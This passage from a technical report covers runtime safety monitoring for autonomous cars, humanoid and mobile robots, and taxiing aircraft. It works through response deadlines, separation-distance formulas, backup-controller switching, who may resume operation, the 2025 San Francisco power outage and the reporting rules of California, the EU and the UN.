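In Denney and Pai's example, the operator let the camera network stay in control for longer. Denney and Pai still count failed disengagements against the original requirement, because a definition based on the operator's looser limit could hide the change that the indicator should expose. If three of the four late disengagements fell within the looser limit, for example, the count would drop from four failures to one, and the indicator would pass.

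UL 4600 requires teams to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it, as Ratiu and colleagues explain. A team can then keep the same definition and compare the rate before and after each software update or operating change, rather than combining all the data. The team also needs to choose the measure of exposure carefully. If a new route has half as many pedestrians per mile, misses per 1,000 miles could halve with no improvement in the detector, whereas misses per 1,000 pedestrians would stay the same.

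Sometimes a looser requirement is justified, for instance because a wider runway leaves more room for error. The team can then add a metric for the new requirement, but it should also keep counting against the original. Otherwise each relaxation becomes the starting point for the next, and nobody can see how far the system has moved from the one that passed its tests.

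## Working out the response and its deadline

A threshold determines when an alarm sounds. Engineers then have to decide what the system should do and how fast. They can work out the time limit backwards from the last moment at which any available response could still prevent harm:

detection delay + decision time + time to take effect < time until no available response prevents harm

The time on the right starts when the assumption fails. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour stops perceiving an object 40 metres ahead. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to stop. It can therefore travel another 24 metres, which takes 1.7 seconds, before it must be braking fully. The 400-millisecond detection delay from the earlier example leaves 1.3 seconds for choosing to brake and for the brakes to build up force.

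If the error begins when the object is only 20 metres ahead, the limit is 0.3 seconds, so the alarm sounds too late to avoid a collision by braking. The team then needs a faster monitor or a slower car. At 30 kilometres an hour, the limit is back to 1.7 seconds.

Nobody knows exactly when an assumption failed, so the specification should count the deadline from the alarm, after subtracting the longest detection delay from the time available. It should also state what must have happened by the deadline. In the first example, the car must be braking fully within 1.3 seconds of the alarm, or at rest within 3.6 seconds. "Brake within 3.6 seconds" would be dangerous because it would let the car start braking when it should already have stopped.

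### Time limits for cars and industrial plants

Road-vehicle engineers use the fault-tolerant time interval, which the ISO 26262 safety standard defines as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval.

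The hazardous event comes before any injury. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes it as a state of the vehicle and its surroundings that may lead to harm, such as a car without brakes approaching a queue. Deciding when that state begins is difficult, and *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that current practice relies on subjective judgement. A team should therefore record which event it chose as the end of the interval. A learned controller can misread an unfamiliar scene without any fault in the electronics, so its interval has to start when the assumption fails instead of when a fault occurs.

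Industrial control has a similar limit called process safety time. It is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. This definition comes from the IEC 61508 standard, as quoted in *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users.

In practice, engineers also use the term for a shorter period that starts at the alarm. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a standard definition that starts at the failure, but their formula starts at the alarm setting:

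process safety time = (value at the hazardous event − alarm setting) / rate of change

One of their examples is a gas compressor with a normal outlet temperature of 62°C, an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 2 degrees a minute (an invented rate), it would reach the limit 29 minutes after leaving normal but only 20 minutes after the alarm. A 25-minute response planned from the first figure and started at the alarm would finish five minutes too late. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) avoids this confusion by giving the time after the trip point its own name, the available response time.

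A common rule is that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, treats the other half as an allowance for equipment that slows with age. A response time that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in ten years, so a function that just met the rule when new would then use all the available time. Dearden prefers to estimate how much each part will slow and require the whole chain to meet the limit at the end of its service life. For clean sensors and valves, Dearden suggests allowing 2 per cent a year, "for want of anything better". Those figures may not suit a robot's brakes, so a team should time the complete response when the system is new and repeat the test regularly.

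### Keeping a robot clear of a walking person

When a robot and a person are moving towards each other, the limit is easier to express as a distance. The robot moves at speed v and the person at speed w. The robot starts braking after a total delay T, then decelerates at rate a.

1. During the delay, the gap closes by (v + w)T.
2. The robot then needs a braking distance of v²/2a.
3. Braking takes v/a seconds, during which the person walks wv/a.
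4. A clearance C must remain, to allow for outstretched arms and errors in measured positions.

The robot must therefore start its response while the gap is at least

S = (v + w)T + v²/2a + wv/a + C

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses the same terms, with separate allowances for reach and for each position error. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, includes the formulas in a normative annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

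The example below uses a mobile robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed during the delay | (1.5 + 1.6) × 0.5 | 1.55 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 1.5² / (2 × 2) | 0.56 m |
| Person's walk while the robot brakes | 1.6 × 1.5 / 2 | 1.20 m |
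| Clearance | | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 3.61 m |

The robot's braking accounts for less than a sixth of the total. Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 31 centimetres, which is more than the whole clearance. T must therefore be the longest delay, including the worst-case running time of any learned perception, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes. A slow robot arm needs much less room. With the speeds and delays in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), the formula gives about 35 centimetres.

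The gap between the robot and a person keeps shrinking while the robot brakes, so *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest gap over the whole stop. The result depends on the person's assumed speed. A child running at 3 metres a second would require a gap of 5.4 metres. The formula also covers only the time until the robot stops, so it does not prevent someone from walking into a stationary robot.

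The robot need not stop whenever someone comes within 3.61 metres. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the distance rule into a speed limit for the current gap. Solving the formula above for v gives

v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − w

In the example, the speed limit is 1.2 metres a second at a gap of 3 metres, 0.6 at 2 metres and zero at 1.1 metres. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule, reducing the speed linearly between an outer boundary and an inner one, where the robot stops. With boundaries at 3.61 and 1.1 metres, this rule would also be safe here because its speeds always stay below the calculated limit.

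A fixed light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a line, needs a different calculation. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard formula S = KT + C to a humanoid robot that moves small cubes along a conveyor. S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard, K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, T is the total delay, and C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. The delay includes 11 milliseconds for the curtain, up to 39 milliseconds for the wireless link and up to a second for the robot to come to a balanced standstill. It adds up to about 1.1 seconds, so the curtain must be at least 1.8 metres plus C from the hazard.

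That total is too low for a worst case. The wireless link can be silent for up to 192 milliseconds before the system treats it as lost, and using this figure raises the delay to 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2 metres. When the team cut communications in 12 trials, the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to stop. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so Ding and colleagues limit its speed and the points it may visit.

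### Switching to a backup controller

The distance rule is a special case of the Simplex architecture, which pairs a learned controller with the kind of simple, verified backup that Zheng and colleagues recommend. The switching rule has to act while the backup can still recover the system. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a version that works as follows:

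1. At each time step, the main controller proposes a command and a plan for the steps after it.
2. A checker simulates the plan to see whether it leads safely into the recoverable region, meaning the states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. If it does, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest of the plan as an escape route.
4. If it does not, the system rejects the new plan, follows the stored escape route into the recoverable region, and leaves the backup in control from then on.

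Nothing the learned controller outputs can endanger the system, so engineers have to verify only the backup, the checker and the model used in the simulation. The decision time in the inequality includes the time the simulation takes at every step.

For the mobile robot, the backup is the brakes. At 1.5 metres a second, they can keep the robot clear of the person as long as the gap is at least 2.06 metres when braking starts. The gap closes by 1.55 metres during the delay before braking starts, so the switch has to act at 3.61 metres.

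If the switch acts 0.2 seconds late, the gap is 0.62 metres smaller than planned. The clearance is 0.3 metres, so the robot reaches the person while still moving, even though its brakes work perfectly. The proof that the backup works applies only inside the recoverable region, and the robot has already left it.

A wrong estimate of the system's state has the same effect. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that the usual guarantees assume the switch receives the true state, or an estimate with limited random error, and that any lag in the estimate adds to the delay. If the robot is moving at 1.8 metres a second but its sensors report 1.5, the switch acts at 3.61 metres when the robot needs 4.25. The allowances for position error do not cover this error in speed. The team should calculate the switching distance from the highest speed consistent with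 the sensor's accuracy. The monitoring specification should also include the backup's assumptions, such as the grip of the floor.

### Choosing a response

Braking is only one possible response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the possible harm. Slight uncertainty may justify slowing down or taking another look, while losing a safety-critical sensor may require the fallback immediately.

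| Response | When it suits | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower speed restores the margin | The danger does not depend on speed |
| Restrict, for example by disabling a skill or closing off an area | Only one ability is in doubt | The system needs that ability to get out of its present situation |
| Hand over to a person | There is time, and someone is ready | The person lacks time or information |
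| Reach a minimal risk condition | Normal operation has to end | The manoeuvre relies on whatever has failed |
| Shut down | The machine is safe without power | It is balancing, carrying a load or in traffic |

Each response stops being possible at a different time. A car with a failing sensor may have 20 seconds to reach the next exit, ten to reach the hard shoulder and three to stop in its lane. A specification should therefore list the responses in order of preference and give each a deadline, so that the system does not keep attempting one that is no longer possible.

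Stopping in a traffic lane protects whatever is in front of the car but creates a hazard for traffic behind it. A driver following at 110 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of two seconds and the same braking as in the first example, needs 139 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it. Continuing slowly to the hard shoulder is safer, provided the car can still sense the path ahead.

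Pulling over can be the wrong response too. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autonomous taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misread the situation, and the planner pulled over when the car should have stayed still. A specification that names pulling over as the response also needs a check that nobody is under or against the car.

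Cutting the power makes a humanoid robot fall, so its minimal risk condition is usually a balanced stand. Ding and colleagues point out that this state depends on the robot's balance software continuing to work, whereas an industrial arm stays stopped with its power off. A robot in the middle of a step also has to put its foot down before it can stand still, so the deadline must allow for the point in its stride from which stopping takes longest.

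At high speed, even a careful stop may be impossible. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, found in simulation that upright stops became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres a second. Their system attempts a stop only if two learned estimates agree that it is feasible. Otherwise, it makes the joints resist movement as the robot falls. This may protect the robot better than a failed attempt to stay upright, but it does not protect anyone within falling distance.

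It is better to act before that choice arises. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to start the fallback while a safe stop is still likely. The design resembles Simplex, but it has no safety proof because a neural network estimates the edge of the recoverable region.

### When a handover is too slow

When a system hands over to a person, the time budget has to include the time that person needs to notice the alarm, understand the problem, choose an action and carry it out. Akintoye and Harrow used simulations of part of a chemical plant to calculate how long operators would have in three emergencies: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a column and a falling liquid level. Industry guidance recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes if a plant relies on an operator's response to an alarm for safety.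 Operators would have had far less time in all three emergencies, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as effective safety protection.

The guidance gives a cautious planning figure rather than a measurement, and a skilled operator might respond in two minutes. But a safety case has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones, including when the operator is dealing with several other alarms. An automatic shutdown should therefore contain such emergencies, and the alarm should give the operator an additional chance to act earlier.

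Drivers can respond much faster than that, but they have much less time in a car. In the opening example, the car had 1.3 seconds after the alarm. A passenger who needs six seconds to look up from a book, understand the road and take the wheel cannot help, because the car would travel 83 metres in that time and the object was 40 metres away. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise leaves many contact, balance and collision hazards to automatic protection because people react too slowly.

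A handover can work if the system detects the problem in advance and can keep operating safely in the meantime. Suppose a car at 90 kilometres an hour detects roadworks 300 metres ahead that lie outside its operational design domain. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 104 metres to stop, so it can wait 7.8 seconds before it has to brake. A driver who takes over in six seconds avoids the stop, but if the driver needs ten, the car must stop by itself.

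The specification for this case could require the car to request a takeover immediately and begin braking seven seconds later unless the driver has control. The time limit depends on the road and the brakes, so a study showing that drivers usually take over in five seconds would not justify removing the automatic stop. The request should also state the hazard and the time remaining. Otherwise the driver will use part of the seven seconds to work out the reason for the request.

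### Deadlines to contain, diagnose and restore

Containing a hazard, finding its cause and returning to normal operation need separate deadlines, because a single deadline would be too late for containment or too early for the other two. The inequality at the start of this section sets the deadline for containment, which applies even if the cause is still unknown. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against continuing high-risk operation unchanged just because the diagnosis is uncertain.

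The time allowed for diagnosis depends partly on how long the containment will last. A humanoid standing still uses up its battery, and a car on the hard shoulder remains exposed to passing traffic. The time also depends on how often the rest of the fleet meets the triggering condition. If 100 cars run the same software and each meets the condition about once a week, about 14 more events will occur during a one-day diagnosis. The operator should restrict the whole fleet during the investigation if those events could injure someone.

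Restoring service should depend on conditions rather than a deadline. In Ding and colleagues' design, the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and reset the system. An operator may set a target time for restoring service, but the machine must never restart just because that time has arrived. If the system may try to recover automatically, the specification should limit the number of attempts, since each one can add wear or cause another unwanted contact.

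The invented containment deadline for the taxiing aircraft required it to stop within five seconds of the threshold crossing. Suppose the outer wheels are then 10 metres from the pavement edge. At the sideways drift of 1.1 metres a second from the earlier example, the aircraft would move less than 6 metres towards the edge in five seconds, so the deadline is short enough to keep it on the pavement. But stopping from 25 knots in that time requires an average deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, which may not be possible on a wet runway. If the aircraft has already slowed to 10 knots at the warning level, about 1 metre per second squared is enough.

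| Task | Requirement for the aircraft | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | At rest within five seconds of the threshold crossing | Sideways drift and remaining pavement |
| Keep contained | Control tower informed before the next landing aircraft can no longer abort its approach | Other traffic on the runway |
| Diagnose | Cause found before another aircraft taxis on the same camera software | Exposure of the rest of the fleet |
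| Restore | No deadline; position confirmed, cause resolved and release given | Conditions for safe operation |

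## Naming the authority that resolves each event

So far, the entry for the taxiing aircraft lists one resolving authority, the duty ground supervisor, which is enough to get one stopped aircraft moving again. But someone must also decide whether other aircraft may keep using the same camera software, and whether 0.3 was the right threshold. The supervisor may not know enough to answer either question and, with an aircraft blocking the runway, has a strong reason to prefer the quickest option.

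### Five separate powers

The authority field covers five powers: triggering the response, confirming the event, overriding the system, resuming operation and changing the threshold. The table divides these powers among invented holders for the aircraft.

| Power | Holder | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the stop | On-board monitor; the supervisor and control tower can also order a stop | Five seconds |
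| Confirm the event | Supervisor, who checks the aircraft's position | Minutes |
| Override | Supervisor, who can have the stopped aircraft towed; nobody can cancel a stop while the aircraft is moving | Until the next landing |
| Resume | Supervisor for this aircraft, after an engineer has signed off the cause; fleet manager for the others | No limit |
| Change the threshold | Safety-case owner, the person responsible for keeping the safety case valid | Days or weeks |

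Several people or systems can share the power to trigger a stop, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed one. But the trigger has to lead to a response that works. In October 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test car mistook a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. After the shutdown, nothing else took control in time to prevent the collision.

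Whoever confirms an event needs evidence that was not selected by the party under suspicion. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, mentioned earlier, belonged to Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder that stores, in read-only form, at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. The dragging came after the impact, so a recorder that met only this minimum would have missed it.

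Operators should be able to make a system more cautious easily, and less cautious only with difficulty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets a "remote intervention operator" ask the vehicle to make an emergency stop, but lets the operator confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes only while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may ask it to move to a better place at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. The operator may never drive the vehicle. California allows remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time, and treats them separately from remote assistants, who only advise the vehicle or give it new goals. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, both must be able to stop a vehicle and keep it stopped.

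More than one authority can have the power to let a system resume. After the Pony.ai crash, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepted the company's software fix as sufficient, but California reinstated the company's permit only on condition that a safety driver sat in the car. Where two bodies must agree, the specification should name both and keep the system stopped until both have agreed.

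Anyone burdened by the alarms should not have the power to change a threshold. In Denney and Pai's example, the operator loosened the limits that were delaying its own traffic. In California, a manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before it adds areas or road types, changes its operating hours, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour or removes a restriction listed on its permit. Loosening a monitor threshold is not on that list, so the company has to decide for itself who may approve it.

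### Choosing holders who can act in time

A power is useless to someone who learns of the event too late to use it. The times below are rough planning figures.

| Holder | Time to act | Powers that suit the holder |
|---|---|---|
| On-board protection | Up to a few seconds | Trigger |
| Remote operator | Tens of seconds, if free | Confirm and override, for one vehicle |
| Site or fleet manager | Minutes | Trigger a pause across an area; resume |
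| Safety-case owner | Days | Change the threshold; decide whether the safety case still holds |
| Manufacturer | Days to months | Confirm the cause and supply a fix for every site |
| Regulator | Hours to weeks | Restrict a fleet; permit it to resume |

People often take over too slowly, so on-board protection has to trigger any response due within seconds. It should not determine when the system resumes operation.

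The time to act includes any time spent asking for permission, such as the time a manager takes to approve a remote operator's request to stop a car. The entry should name a role that someone fills whenever the system is running, rather than an individual who might be unavailable. If a manufacturer's robots work in a customer's warehouse, the two companies need to agree in advance who can stop one robot, who can stop all of them and who can restart them.

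### Handing an event to a person

A handover message should contain:

1. which vehicle or robot is affected, where it is and who may be in danger;
2. which assumption failed, when it failed and the latest reading;
3. what the system has already done, and how long it can safely stay in that state;
4. the decision needed and its deadline;
5. what the system will do if nobody answers.

People tend to leave out the last two. "Car stopped, please advise" could describe a car in an empty car park or one on a railway crossing.

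A message can reach a screen without anyone reading it, so the sender should keep responsibility until a named person accepts the event. An automatic acknowledgement is not enough, because it proves only that the server is running. Having the person who accepts the event repeat the vehicle number and intended action back to the sender helps expose a mix-up. The log should record who accepted the event and when.

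The entry also needs to set a time limit for each request and name who to contact next if no one answers. The last step must be one the machine can take alone. Here is an invented example for a robotaxi at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

| Time without an accepted reply | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car stops before the junction and asks a remote operator |
| 20 seconds | The request also goes to a second team |
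| 45 seconds | The car stops waiting: it crosses as at a four-way stop if the way is clear, or pulls over if it can |
| 2 minutes | If the car is still blocking a lane, the fleet manager sends someone to move it |

The step at 45 seconds allows the car to go if the operator has not replied. That is acceptable only if the safety case supports crossing without human confirmation, so that the reply is an extra precaution. If the safety case relies on the reply, the car has to pull over or wait.

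The second team must be qualified as well as available. California lets a company assign a remote-assistance request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request, so a manager who steps in to clear a backlog may not be allowed to answer requests. The second team also should not share a power supply or phone network with the first. For driverless vehicles, California requires a redundant communications network and a description of what the vehicle can do if the link fails.

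### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, affecting about 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm its choice first.

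Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It also reports that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and that some cars waiting for replies added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights.

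Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours, according to the California State Assembly. The count does not separate cars awaiting a reply from cars stuck in traffic. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that at least one city official said the stalled cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

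Each car appears to have monitored its own situation adequately, since it recognised the dark signal and requested help when uncertain. But the assumption that someone would answer promptly was wrong. Waymo's account mentions no limit on the backlog of requests beyond which the service would pause automatically. Such a limit would have been valuable because the outage made many cars request help at once, and a team large enough to handle scattered requests can be far too small when many arrive together.

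This weakness could develop as the fleet grew, even if no one loosened a threshold. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and now says it is adapting them to its current scale. By December 2025 it had more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities. The checks had worked in smaller outages, which may have made the assumption look safer than it was. An entry that relies on human replies should therefore require a new review whenever the fleet grows by a stated amount.

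Several parties could have acted, but each had a problem:

- Remote staff could answer the cars, but they had a backlog.
- Waymo's managers could pause the service. They did so on Saturday evening, after an outage that had begun in the afternoon.
- Dispatchers could only telephone the company and wait.
- The DMV could suspend or revoke Waymo's permit, but its rules at the time gave it no power to impose anything milder.

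Accounts differ on what led to the pause. Waymo links it to the length of the outage and to city officials' appeal for people to stay off the streets. The Assembly's paper reports that the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand the cars' removal. Both may be true, but a city should not need its mayor to step in to have the cars removed. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

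Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also promised better emergency procedures. The update should reduce requests to staff, but it removes some human checks, and its safety depends on how often staff caught a mistake. Suppose the cars had sent requests at 700 of the 7,000 signals, and staff would have refused one in 100. Without the checks, seven cars would have crossed when they should have waited. Waymo would need to review its past refusals to estimate the real figure.

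In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), two critics called for additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Philip Koopman, whose work on safety indicators is discussed earlier in this report, also argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, also called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

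Koopman's point is the more serious challenge to Waymo's remedy, because information about power cuts will not help a car that meets rubble or a collapsed overpass. Backup staff would help with any sudden rise in requests, but not if the disaster also cut the communication links. A large fleet therefore needs spare staff, and each car needs a safe action to take when it gets no reply. Tying permits to fleet size also makes sense, because several hundred stalled cars can block a fire engine's route, whereas 20 are a nuisance.

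### California's new rules

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions took effect at once and others would follow. The main duties towards emergency services began on 1 July. A 2024 state law had already called for an emergency telephone line and for emergency zones that driverless cars must avoid, so these duties were not simply a reaction to the outage.

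| Need | During the outage | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher reaches someone who can get a car moved | One call on hold for 53 minutes | Trained staff answer within 30 seconds |
| The city clears cars from an area | The mayor contacted the chief executive | An emergency official sends a message, and the company directs its fleet out within two minutes |
| The state limits a service without ending it | Possible only if the company agreed | The DMV can impose restrictions |

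The 30-second rule applies to the telephone line and to the voice link at the vehicle. The people who answer must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a receptionist who puts the caller on hold would not satisfy the rule. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.

Both time limits cover only the first step. The rules allow 30 seconds for answering a call but set no deadline for moving the car. They allow two minutes for sending the instruction to the fleet, but the cars may take much longer to leave. In an outage like San Francisco's, a car might have to cross several junctions with no working signals to get out, and if it requested confirmation at each one, it would join the same queue as before. A company's own specification should therefore add a deadline for the last car to leave, or at least to stop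 where it is not blocking anyone.

The emergency official sets how long the zone lasts and can extend it. Once that time runs out, the rules no longer require the cars to stay away, even if the official was too busy to send an extension. A cautious company would ask the official before sending cars back. The city also has to prepare in advance, because once an official asks to use the system, the company has up to 30 business days to explain how to send the messages. The two-minute rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it doesn't cover the heavy driverless trucks that the same regulations now permit.

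In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV could only suspend Cruise's permit, revoke it or negotiate. It negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet. Its new powers over a whole fleet let it order fewer vehicles in a given area, shorter operating hours or a person in each vehicle. It can also narrow the operational design domain, for example by place, road type or weather. The DMV's announcement lists speed as a possible limit. The regulation does not name speed, but its list of restrictions is explicitly open-ended.

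The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before restricting a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will get worse, before an investigation could finish. Cars that delay ambulances could meet that definition. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in place meanwhile. The DMV lifts a restriction once the company's evidence convinces it that the problem has been dealt with.

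These powers are still far too slow for a blocked junction. They suit a pattern of events over many runs, such as one company's cars repeatedly obstructing fire engines.

### What companies must report in California

Regulators can use their powers only if they hear about events. California's rules set different deadlines for different reports to the DMV.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crashes | The same deadlines as for federal crash reports |
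| Safety defects, from companies with deployment permits | The day the company files with NHTSA |
| Police notices of traffic violations | 72 hours after receipt, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as a priority |
| System failures, immobilised vehicles and miles driven | Monthly, on the first business day from the 15th of the next month |
| Hard braking during testing | Monthly, by the 30th of the next month |

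Police could begin issuing the violation notices on 1 July 2026. The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the regulations took effect. That date was 26 August if the 120 days ran from the day the DMV adopted the regulations. According to the Assembly's paper, all the monthly reports except those on braking cover companies with deployment permits as well as those still testing.

When police stop a driverless car, they leave the notice in the car, and the company must pass it to the DMV. If the company loses the notice, the DMV may never learn of it. When police record a violation without stopping the car, the officer must send the DMV a copy directly, which is safer. The Assembly's paper also notes that the rules attach no specific penalty to a notice.

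The immobilisation report covers how long the car stood still, whether it blocked emergency crews or a railway line, and whether other cars from the same company had stopped within 50 metres. These are the right details to collect after San Francisco. However, the rules define an immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Read literally, this excludes a car that waits ten minutes for a reply and then drives on by itself. The reporting form makes this less clear by including an option for cars that moved on a remote assistant's command. A company that wants to learn from such waits should count them all, whether or not it has to report them.

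### Federal, European and United Nations rules

The main US federal duty is to report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued in April 2025 and effective from 16 June that year. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, and it covers driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash is reportable if the system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it and the result was serious, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag. The order does not cover a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, so the San Francisco stoppages would not have been reportable.

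The order's future has been uncertain. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order, but complained that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to report crashes. In 2026, NHTSA sought to reinstate official approval for collecting the reports for another three years, with changes (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*). If NHTSA rescinds the order, companies testing in California must still report crashes under its June 2025 terms.

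The European Union's 2022 regulation remains in force, in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. It requires manufacturers to report their systems' in-use performance data to the authorities that approve vehicle types. The regulation distinguishes the data a manufacturer collects from the data it reports. The collected data also includes information from other sources, which matters because a company's own logs may not show that its car delayed a fire engine.

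The United Nations rules of June 2026 consist of two texts. Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets out harmonised requirements for countries to use in their own laws. Besides continuous monitoring, manufacturers' duties include audited safety management systems, performance reports and data storage in each vehicle, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the global regulation also requires a safety case.

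According to a report from the forum's March session, published on GlobalAutoRegs, both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting from service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. That makes the reporting thresholds especially important. In May, the working group issued guidance with reporting templates that define thresholds for "critical occurrences", but it still listed putting in-service monitoring into practice among its unfinished tasks.

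The start date also needs checking, because UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after their adoption, whereas The Korea Herald reported January 2027. If the later date is correct, Regulation No. 185 would not yet bind anyone in December 2026. Manufacturers can prepare by giving each relevant entry a reporting threshold, a deadline and the name of the approval authority that receives the report.

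That authority may be in another country. While the UN regulation was still a draft, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Because a car could cause problems outside the country that approved it, the entry should also name a local body that can keep the car off the road until the approving authority acts.

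Authorities also need to tell one another what they have done. A proposal to amend an older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, would have manufacturers report critical incidents to the approval authorities. Each authority would then have 14 days to enter details of any remedial action in a shared database. The fleet's operator should have contained the danger well before then.

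## Testing whether the monitor works and alarms in time

A completed specification implies that an alarm will sound early enough for the response to prevent harm. Many tests don't confirm this because they check only whether the alarm sounds.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed events | Share of real failures with no alarm, or with an alarm too late to act on |
| False alarms | Alarms while the assumption still holds, per run or per hour |
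| Detection delay | Time from the failure of the assumption to the alarm |
| Harm prevented | Accidents without the monitor, minus accidents with it |
| Availability lost | Useful operation given up because of the monitor |

Harm prevented and availability lost depend on the response as well as the alarm, so a team has to measure both again whenever the response changes. Accidents that the response causes reduce the harm prevented.

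It can be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been needless or it may have prevented a crash. *Physical AI* therefore calls for labeling an alarm as false only after checking independent evidence of whether a failure was developing.

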